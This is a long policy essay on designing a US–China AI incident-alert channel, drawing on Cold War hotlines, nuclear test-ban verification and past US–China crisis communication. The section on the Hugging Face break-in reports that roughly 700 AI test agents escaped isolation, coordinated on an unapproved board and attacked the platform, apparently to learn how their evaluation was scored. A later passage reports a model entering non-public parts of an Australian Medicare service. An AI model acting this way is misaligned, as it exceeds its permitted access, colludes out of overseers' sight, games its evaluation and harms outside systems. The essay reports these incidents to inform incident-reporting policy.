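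The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), each contain one sentence about the AI channel. Bessent added in his November speech that either country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's announcement doesn't include the words "promptly", "serious" or "its models".

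The governments have not publicly settled what each side must report, how fast, through which office, in what format, or what follow-up questions the receiving side may ask. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on staffing, thresholds or follow-up a week after Bessent's speech, and neither government had published any by early December.

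### What counts as an incident

In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The same duty applied if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. The threshold in both cases was a risk of nuclear war, so neither side had to report a dropped bomb or a fire at a remote air base that carried no such risk.

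States chose a different threshold after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation. By September, governments had negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which both the United States and China later joined. It requires a state to report an accident if the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country.

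Either test could work for AI. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes something close to the 1971 test. According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), he wants a military hotline on which a government could explain that its AI had acted by mistake or without orders, or that it did not yet know what had happened. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The two countries also need a shared definition of "incident".

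Bessent's phrase "its models" would cause problems in a formal text. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and AsiaOne reported that Bessent told CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. If a criminal in a third country used one of them to attack an American hospital, the incident would involve a Chinese model, but Beijing might know nothing about it. A duty covering only the AI systems operated by a country's own companies and agencies would be much easier to keep.

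### How fast, and through which office

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to transmit, decode and translate. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it at the end of August. Its best-known early use came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* and President Lyndon Johnson used the line to explain to Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the scene. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flights for an intervention. War on the Rocks reports that the two sides used the line dozens of times, and that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983.

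A leaders' hotline suits a few grave messages a year. For routine notices, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, both staffed day and night. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gave at least 24 hours' notice of any test launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. A duty officer could send the notice without asking a president. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents too, which is probably the closest precedent for the AI channel. The Obama administration used the link in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election.

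A notice can also reach the right government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off Norway and reported a possible missile attack. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on for the first time in an alert. The rocket was scientific, and Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

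Choosing offices to run the AI channel is difficult. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, while the United States divides it among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, as Baptista and Chen explain. Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the talks, do not run either country's military warning systems. The simplest American choice might be the State Department's centre, which is staffed around the clock and has long experience with Russian notices. Beijing would have to name an office that could reach both the armed forces and the AI companies.

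No hotline will help in the first seconds of an incident. Jiang warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. The channel could still help in the hours afterwards, while officials decide whether to retaliate. It would therefore make sense for a government to send a very short notice within an hour or two of learning of the incident, reporting that something has happened and that nobody ordered it. It would then send a full account some days later.

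A government also has to hear about an incident before it can report it. Under California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. The two sets of rules cover different kinds of incidents, but if companies met these deadlines, Beijing would often hear from them much sooner. Washington would struggle to promise China notice within a day if American companies had 15 days to report an incident.

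### Written notices and follow-up questions

Berkowitz notes that some people have likened the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the 1963 hotline, which was a pair of teleprinters. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which gave leaders time to think and left less room for a mistranslated remark. The risk reduction centres went further by using fixed formats, so an officer could fill in a form instead of composing a letter.

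A first notice about an AI incident could fit on half a page:

- when the operator noticed the incident, and whether the system is still running
- what kind of system it is and who operates it
- which computers or weapons it affected, and in which countries
- whether anyone ordered the action, as far as the sender knows
- a named official who will answer questions, and when the next message will come

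The form leaves out how the system got past its safeguards. The receiving government would want this information most, but the sender would be most reluctant to give it because the explanation could help someone repeat the attack.

Older agreements differ on whether the sender must answer questions. The 1971 agreement allowed either side to request information about an unexplained nuclear incident but did not oblige the other to reply. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents requires a state that reports an accident to respond promptly to questions from affected countries, as far as it reasonably can. An AI agreement could copy the 1986 rule but limit it to questions about whether the danger is over and what the receiver should do to protect itself.

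The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set up a yearly meeting to deal with harder questions. The two navies had spent years harassing each other, and their ships had sometimes collided. The agreement banned particular acts, such as simulating an attack by aiming guns at the other side's ships. Captains could complain through naval attachés, and officers went through the cases at the yearly meeting. Because the text listed forbidden acts, they had something definite to argue about. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued through most of the tense years of the 1980s. It probably helped that the meetings were between sailors and mostly out of the public eye.

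In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum for AI incidents. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some practical value in attending. The forum would also need technical staff. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that the existing hotlines lack people with the expertise to judge how significant an AI incident is. For example, a general who hears that an AI agent has "escaped its sandbox", the closed environment where developers test it, will want an expert who can tell them whether that is serious.

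### The US–China record

The United States and China have set up several communication lines and forums since 1998, but China has often failed to use them when they were most needed.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 set up regular meetings between the US and Chinese defence ministries on safety at sea. It was partly modelled on the US–Soviet agreement of 1972 but lacked the earlier agreement's list of forbidden acts. That April, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced a secure telephone link between the two presidents.

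American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people, and Washington called it a mistake. American calls on the new hotline went unanswered, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, and Jiang Zemin did not speak to Clinton for a week. Calls went unanswered again in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The 1998 maritime agreement had no rules for intercepting aircraft and did not require either side to answer a call.

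In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link of their own. A call requires 48 hours' notice, so the link is more useful for diplomacy than for emergencies. In 2014 they signed two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on safe behaviour when ships and aircraft meet. In 2015 they added rules for aircraft and for using the telephone link in a crisis. Both memoranda are voluntary, and the Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

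China cancelled the maritime safety meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry declined, and later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024.

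In one encouraging case, China notified the United States before firing a long-range missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific on 25 September 2024. It was China's first such test over the open ocean in more than forty years, and no agreement between the two countries required the notice. The Pentagon welcomed it as a step in the right direction. China already had a launch notification agreement with Russia, signed in 2009, so Beijing does not object to such duties in principle.

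### Why nobody picked up

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks the main problem is how the Chinese system makes decisions. Baptista and Chen quote her as writing that nobody in it wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. A junior officer who answered the phone before then could say the wrong thing and damage his career.

This explanation also fits the missile test. China chose the date, so officials could agree on the message in advance, and nobody was accusing them of anything. With the balloon, they would have had to answer questions about an embarrassment before their superiors had decided what to say.

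That is probably not the whole explanation. China has also cut contacts to show anger, as it did in 2022, because cancelling a meeting is an easy way to protest. Some Chinese strategists also suspect that safety rules make it more comfortable for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast, and they see no reason to help with that. The two sides don't quite agree on who should talk to whom, either. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes that the United States has long avoided treating China's defence minister as the proper counterpart of its own defence secretary. CSIS also notes that the Chinese account of the May 2026 summit called for better use of communication channels, including military ones, so Beijing's attitude may be changing.

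If Freeman is right, it may help to give the AI channel's duty officers permission in advance to send and acknowledge a first notice, using wording that both leaderships have already approved. The governments could also begin with notices of planned events, since these would not require either side to admit a mistake. A company or an army planning a large test of autonomous hacking agents could announce it beforehand, much as the 1988 agreement required for missile tests.

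### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident that OpenAI called a "warning shot" is a useful test case for a reporting channel. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

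The AI channel did not exist then. If it had, a loose reporting threshold would have covered any case in which an AI agent entered outside computers without permission. A strict one would have covered only incidents that could harm the other country or look like an attack on it.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Would the US have to report it?** | Yes | Probably not, unless the agents had reached Chinese computers or tampered with Chinese models on the platform |
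| **When?** | Soon after OpenAI told the government | Only after investigators found a Chinese connection, perhaps weeks later |
| **Who would report?** | OpenAI to a US agency, and the agency to Beijing | The same, but officials would first have to judge the risk to China |

The strict threshold is weak here because it would have let American officials report nothing until they had finished a full investigation. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models on Hugging Face, so China had an interest in knowing whether the agents had altered any files, and nobody could have ruled that out on the first day.

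But a loose threshold would bring in many other cases. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Under a loose threshold, the United States would have had to notify China of this incident too, although Australia had the most reason to know. Each notice would also show China which American laboratories had trouble containing their agents, so American officials would soon look for reasons not to send them.

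A middle rule seems better. It could cover agents that, without their developer's permission, attack computers outside the developer's control on a scale that officials define beforehand. As an illustration, the threshold could be more than ten agents, or more than an hour before someone stops them. Such a rule would cover the 700 agents at Hugging Face wherever the computers were, but would exclude a lone agent that strayed into a statistics page and stopped.

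The United States would also need to decide which agency OpenAI had to call. Without that decision, Chinese officials might have learned the details only when METR published its report in August.

### When one side can check the other's reports

A government that receives no reports cannot tell whether the other side has had no incidents or has hidden them, unless it has another way to learn about incidents.

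For missile tests this is easy. American satellites detect the heat of a large missile soon after launch, so officials can compare the launches they saw with the notices they received. A launch without a notice is a breach. Most AI incidents are much less visible:

- If agents attack computers in the other country, the victims may notice, although they may not know whose agents they were or whether anyone had ordered the attack.
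- If agents attack computers in their own country, the other government depends on journalists, independent investigators, leaks or its own spies.
- If agents misbehave only inside the developer's own systems, probably nobody outside will know unless an employee talks.

A country can report most of the incidents that others can detect and still leave most of its incidents unreported. Suppose China has 20 reportable incidents in a year, and the United States can detect 5 of them on its own. If China reports 4 of those 5 and nothing else, an American official might conclude that China reports 80% of its incidents, when it has reported only 20%. A government that reported only what it expected others to discover would produce the same record.

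Now suppose China sends 12 notices, and 8 of them concern incidents that the United States would never have discovered on its own. This would be better evidence of good faith, because China could safely have kept quiet about those 8. But China would still have failed to report one incident that the United States discovered and 7 others that it did not.

A verifiable duty to report would therefore have to be narrower than Bessent's "serious incidents". It could cover attacks by AI agents on computers in the other country, where that country's government could at least compare the notice with the victim's account. The governments could still report other incidents voluntarily, as long as neither treated silence as proof that nothing had happened.

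It is harder to check that a notice is true than that it was sent. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. The receiver could ask for the instructions given to the AI agents and the records of what they did, but the sender could edit or invent those. A false notice might even help the attacker by delaying the response. Officials would need to compare each explanation with records from the victims' own computers, and a notice should not oblige the receiver to lower its defences.

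Verifying a duty to answer test messages would require no intelligence gathering. Operators of the 1963 hotline exchanged test messages every hour, and each side knew at once if the other failed to reply. Washington and Beijing could exchange them daily on the AI channel, even before agreeing on what an incident is. Given the record since 1999, these tests would be useful for showing whether someone answers.

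## Holding technical talks between rival experts

To check almost any promise about AI, experts from both countries would first have to agree on what their tests and instruments can detect. An exception is a promise to answer test messages, which anyone can check. The United States and the Soviet Union began technical talks of this kind about nuclear explosions in 1958, and American and Chinese weapons laboratories tried them in the 1990s. Some of the talks contributed directly to treaties, but the American–Chinese exchanges collapsed amid accusations of spying.

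### What experts can settle

Seismologists can estimate how small an underground explosion their instruments will detect and how often they will mistake an earthquake for one, but they cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept.

Suppose a seismic network would identify 90% of secret tests of a certain size. A state that needed only one test would have a 10% chance of escaping detection. If it needed three, and the chances were independent, it would have a 0.1% chance of hiding them all. Seismologists can estimate the detection rate, and weapons designers can estimate how many tests a cheat would need. Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on what the secret tests would be worth to the cheat and what the treaty is worth to everyone else. In early 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*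 that neither number came from a technical expert.

Technical experts sometimes make political judgments. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, which reported in April 1958 that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The panel also concluded that a test ban would carry small risks and large political advantages, although none of its members were diplomats or political scientists. Opponents of a ban attacked the panel for this, and the physicist Edward Teller added that it had ignored deliberate evasion.

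The table compares four later attempts.

| Talks | Mandate | Members | Product | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Find out whether instruments could detect breaches of a test ban | Scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries, plus a senior Soviet diplomat | An agreed design for a monitoring network | Negotiations opened ten weeks later, but new data soon undercut the design |
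| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | Design and try out an international exchange of seismic data | Government seismologists from many countries | Three worldwide trials | A model for the 1996 test ban treaty's network |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Compare ways of measuring large explosions | American and Soviet weapons scientists | Shared measurements of two explosions | A new protocol and ratification in 1990 |
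| US–China laboratory exchanges, 1994–99 | Share methods for arms control and for securing nuclear material | American and Chinese nuclear laboratories | Workshops and a demonstration in Beijing | Collapse amid espionage charges |

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

When Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts in April 1958, Khrushchev at first refused, saying a test ban was a political matter. Eisenhower tried again, calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales, Moscow took this to mean that a treaty was coming and the experts would fill in the details. Washington meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

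The two governments chose their delegations accordingly. The Americans sent physicists and seismologists, with three fairly junior observers from the State Department. The Soviet team included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat who later led the Soviet side in the treaty negotiations.

The experts agreed quite easily on how to detect explosions in the air and under water. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they did not discuss how to detect explosions millions of kilometres out in space. Underground tests were harder because only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion had taken place, the 1.7-kiloton RAINIER test in Nevada in 1957. The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was by the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every distant station should record an upward movement first, whereas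 an earthquake should produce a downward first movement at some stations.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British team, suggested 160 to 170 land posts, which he believed could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted a system based on Penney's plan on 21 August, but they did not agree on when to hold inspections. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger an inspection automatically, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case and each member to have a veto.

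Eisenhower announced the next day that the United States was ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' report. That October, American scientists recorded more underground tests in Nevada. In January 1959, American negotiators told Tsarapkin that the agreed network would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records an American scientist telling officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from RAINIER.

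More bad news followed. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. A government panel thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic. Soviet officials asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat on it. When experts met again in late 1959 to review the data, they could not agree on a joint statement and attached separate national ones to their report.

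The American revisions were themselves far too pessimistic. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the two countries had almost no such earthquakes. Richards and Zavales conclude that the 1958 network, if built, would have performed much better than American negotiators thought a full ban required.

The experts erred by giving a firm answer based on one small explosion. Governments then built a negotiating position on it, so a normal scientific correction looked like bad faith. Reporting a wide range and agreeing on a date to review it would probably have been safer. This matters for AI because developers may find that a model can do more than their first tests suggested.

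### Twenty years of trial runs

Sweden proposed another approach in the 1970s, and in 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design and try out a worldwide exchange of seismic data. The group's mandate did not allow it to assess whether the system would be good enough for a test ban, so it could keep working through the 1980s, when no government was negotiating a ban.

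In the first trial, in 1984, stations in 37 countries used a telecommunications network built for weather reports to send short numerical summaries of the signals they had recorded. In the second, in 1991, they also sent full recordings of the ground's movement. Four data centres had to work hard to reconcile their lists of events, so the experts planned a single international centre for the third trial. That trial began in 1995, while diplomats in the same city were negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

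The treaty's negotiators could therefore draw on a system that was already running. The network they adopted has 170 seismic stations, close to what Penney had outlined in 1958. Fifty of them send data continuously, and the rest send it on request.

Daley takes the group as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, but warns that an AI version could not take twenty years. Sharing data was also easier for the seismologists because most of their signals came from earthquakes, which are not secret, whereas a recording of an AI laboratory's work could be very valuable to a competitor.

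### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, from 31 March 1976. The two sides promised to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have helped each to interpret the other's explosions, but only after ratification. The United States delayed ratifying, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately, and so never received the data that might have removed the doubt. Both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

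A distant station records an explosion's seismic magnitude, not its yield. To convert one into the other, seismologists need a formula based on explosions of known size, and the Americans mostly had yields from Nevada. Richards and Zavales give the formulas that researchers later published for the two main test sites, with the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(yield)
- Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(yield)

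The constants differ because of geology. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain that variations in the crust and upper mantle give explosions at the Soviet sites stronger P-waves, the fast waves analysts use to calculate magnitude. The rock beneath Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the waves' energy.

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a legal Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would subtract 3.92 and divide by 0.81, which gives 2.67, the logarithm of about 467. The test would seem to have a yield of 467 kilotons, about three times the limit.

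American analysts knew that the sites differed, so they subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada formula, but they disagreed about how large it should be. At 150 kilotons the two formulas differ by 0.40 magnitude units. If an analyst subtracted only 0.20, a legal 150-kiloton test would look like 264 kilotons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a likely violation of the treaty, and many seismologists thought the correction behind that judgement was too small. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates by about a fifth. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) later estimated the yields of 96 explosions in one part of the Semipalatinsk site, using P-waves and two other measures of explosion size.

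The same problem nearly entered a treaty in 1960, when both governments offered to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. American experts thought this meant a limit of about 20 kilotons. By later formulas, it was about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at Semipalatinsk, so the Soviet limit would have been four times stricter than the American one without either side knowing.

### Two explosions in 1988

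The Reagan administration wanted to measure large Soviet tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and how fast it shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. American officials said the method was accurate to within about 30%, while a seismic estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton test, a CORRTEX estimate could therefore range from roughly 115 to 195 kilotons, and a seismic estimate from 75 to 300 kilotons.

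Soviet officials preferred seismic monitoring and wanted to negotiate a complete ban. Some American critics of the administration suspected that it was insisting on CORRTEX to put off such a ban. Many seismologists believed that their own estimates would be nearly as accurate as CORRTEX once they had data from a few Soviet explosions of known yield.

Private scientists made the first breakthrough. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put seismic stations near Semipalatinsk, and American seismologists were working there that summer. They had to switch off their instruments during Soviet nuclear tests, but their presence showed that Moscow could tolerate foreign scientists in a very secret region.

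The US and Soviet governments began formal talks in November 1987 and agreed the next month to design an experiment together. In January 1988 specialists visited each other's test sites. The foreign ministers signed the plan at the Moscow summit in May. Each side would set off one explosion of 100 to 150 kilotons, and both sides would measure each explosion with their own cables near the bomb and seismic stations at home. They also exchanged the yields of some earlier tests.

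The Americans set off their bomb in Nevada on 17 August while Soviet scientists measured the shock. The Soviets set off theirs at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with American scientists and their cables on the site. A later estimate from the P-waves of the Soviet explosion put its yield at 112 kilotons, within the agreed range.

Both methods were needed. An on-site crew can measure an explosion only if the host invites it, and no government would invite foreigners to an illegal test. Seismic stations detect every large explosion, but they need on-site measurements of some of them for calibration. The experiment therefore improved each side's seismic measurements of all the tests its crews would not attend.

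Negotiators used both methods in the protocol that President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed on 1 June 1990. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the yield on site and record the explosion at three seismic stations in the testing country. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock around the hole. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none in September, and it entered into force that December, sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

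The new rights were hardly used. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990, before the treaty entered into force, so American crews never measured one under the protocol. Soviet and then Russian monitors came to Nevada for a few American tests before US testing ended in 1992. Still, the experiment had removed a technical objection that had blocked ratification for years. Better relations under Gorbachev made the experiment possible, and it probably could not have happened in 1983. The two countries took a similar approach to chemical weapons at about the same time, with trial visits to each other's sites.

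### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

In 1994 scientists at the American weapons laboratories of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began a programme of exchanges with their Chinese counterparts. They held workshops on export controls, verifying arms control agreements, and keeping track of nuclear material to prevent theft. In July 1998 they demonstrated equipment for guarding and counting such material at a nuclear institute in Beijing.

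In May 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American nuclear warheads, partly through contacts between scientists. China denied the charges. American intelligence agencies concluded that spring that espionage had helped China's weapons programme, but they could not separate its contribution from those of scientific contacts, open publications and China's own work. The scientific exchanges stopped, though the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in May had also given Beijing its own reasons for ending contacts.

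The workshops covered subjects that were useful to both sides and fairly safe. Cooperation on securing nuclear material resumed some years later, and the two countries opened a joint training centre near Beijing in 2016. But when the politics changed, the scientists who had taken part in the 1990s had no treaty or published agreement to cite in their defence. The Joint Verification Experiment had a signed plan listing the equipment and what it would measure, which American scientists could show to anyone who asked why they had been at Semipalatinsk.

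AI experts would face the same suspicion, and some of the arguments for talking to China would make it worse. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, who values the talks because they show how China is developing AI and where it is failing. She spoke of understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and even exploiting them. A Chinese security official who read this would have good reason not to send China's best engineers to the talks.

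### Why the Geneva talks on AI stalled

American analysts often blame mismatched delegations for what went wrong at the May 2024 Geneva meeting. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give much the same explanation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* disagrees. It finds that the meeting lacked technical expertise overall and that the American channel consisted of generalists from the State Department and the National Security Council.

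The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists participants from China's science, industry and planning ministries and its internet regulator, as well as its foreign ministry. The American officials came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The list doesn't fit a simple contrast between American engineers and Chinese diplomats, but it also doesn't show how much any of the participants knew about testing a model.

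The two governments also had different aims. According to the Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, Beijing called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, rather like its climate talks with Washington, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel on security risks. Moscow and Washington had misread each other in a similar way in 1958, but their scientists had a question they could try to answer with data. The officials in Geneva had a day to exchange views and no technical task, so better technical staff would not have helped much.

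According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the September 2026 talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. This avoided one source of trouble, at least formally. But Greer and Bessent met He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, and none of the four runs an organisation that tests AI models.

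### Finding counterparts

Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap," meaning that the people who know how to test models are usually not the people with power. Both countries have this gap, but their institutions don't match.

| Task | United States | China | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other members of a network called CnAISDA | CAISI is an agency; CnAISDA runs no tests itself |
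| Controlling release | No agency has clear authority | The Cyberspace Administration clears public AI services | Its wider job includes policing online content |
| Classified tests for nuclear risks | The National Nuclear Security Administration, since 2024 | No known equivalent | Each side would fear revealing weapons knowledge |
| Leading the dialogue | The Treasury | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Neither leader controls the testers or the security agencies |

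CAISI is the obvious American participant, since it already tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements. But it is not in a strong position. The White House forced out its new director after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

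On the Chinese side, Singer points to Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results were similar to his company's. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has the expertise, but it is on an American trade blacklist, so its presence would be awkward. Asia Society suggests that the attendance of Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations, would be a sign that China is taking the technical side seriously.

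MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. A sensible division would have Bessent and He approve the mandate and settle disputes, while CAISI and a Chinese laboratory named by Beijing run the work. The Chinese laboratory would need written authority from the government, because otherwise its scientists could agree to something that no ministry felt bound to carry out. Company engineers should advise both teams, since they know the models best, but they should not decide what the governments discuss, because they have products to protect.

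### How much to ask of the dialogue

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, argue for a modest exchange of methods without bargaining. Each side would explain how it tests for and reduces a short list of dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither would make its own safety work depend on what the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls, China's policy of publishing its models and Chinese access to American models, because any of these could turn the meeting into a trade negotiation. They do not want the talks to aim for a treaty, or even shared norms.

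Technical talks would be easy to start and would suit the current American government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, as Stan reported, but exchanging testing methods would not impose any controls. However, officials would find it hard to tell whether the talks were useful or merely polite.

IFP also wants the dialogue to prepare for verification. It worries about AI systems that take over the research needed to build better AI, which could make capabilities grow faster than companies can test them. Governments would decide in advance which research activities pose severe risks and at what threshold. They would steer resources away from those activities only if a company crossed the threshold, so IFP is not proposing an immediate slowdown. For the SI dialogue, IFP recommends joint guidelines for managing these risks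 and early discussions about which verification technologies each side would use and whether the other government or a third party should do the checking. IFP cites the voluntary safety commitments that companies from both countries signed in Seoul in 2024 as a precedent for common guidelines.

The best argument for IFP's approach is that preparation takes time. Even the Joint Verification Experiment, which drew on decades of seismology, took nine months from the decision to the second explosion. If the two governments waited for an emergency before asking their experts how to check a limit on AI, they would probably have to choose between a limit nobody could check and no limit at all. But IFP also wants tighter controls on chip exports, partly to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. Beijing might well conclude that the verification preparations were part of the same effort to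 hold China back.

The two proposals are easier to combine than they look. Washington and Beijing could give AI experts a mandate as narrow as that of the Group of Scientific Experts. The experts would measure what each testing or monitoring method can detect and what secrets it reveals, as Daley also recommends, and their governments would decide whether to use any of the methods. MacCarthy and Schonander might object that even this introduces arms control by stealth. A public mandate that commits neither side to a limit should partly answer that objection.

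### A first joint exercise

Singer suggests that the talks begin with how to organise *red teams*, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He would not let either side share the prompts it uses to extract sensitive information, or specialised knowledge in fields like biology. The American government's new cyber tests could not be shared either, because the benchmark is classified under an executive order of June 2026. A joint exercise would therefore need its own tests, and models that each side is willing to let the other examine.

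Models that anyone can download meet that second requirement. The two teams could choose one American and one Chinese model and together write a few hundred harmless tasks, such as finding flaws planted in software made for the exercise. Each team would run all the tasks on both models, using its own computers, and the teams would exchange results on the same day. They would then visit each other's laboratories, watch some of the tests being rerun, and work out why their results differed.

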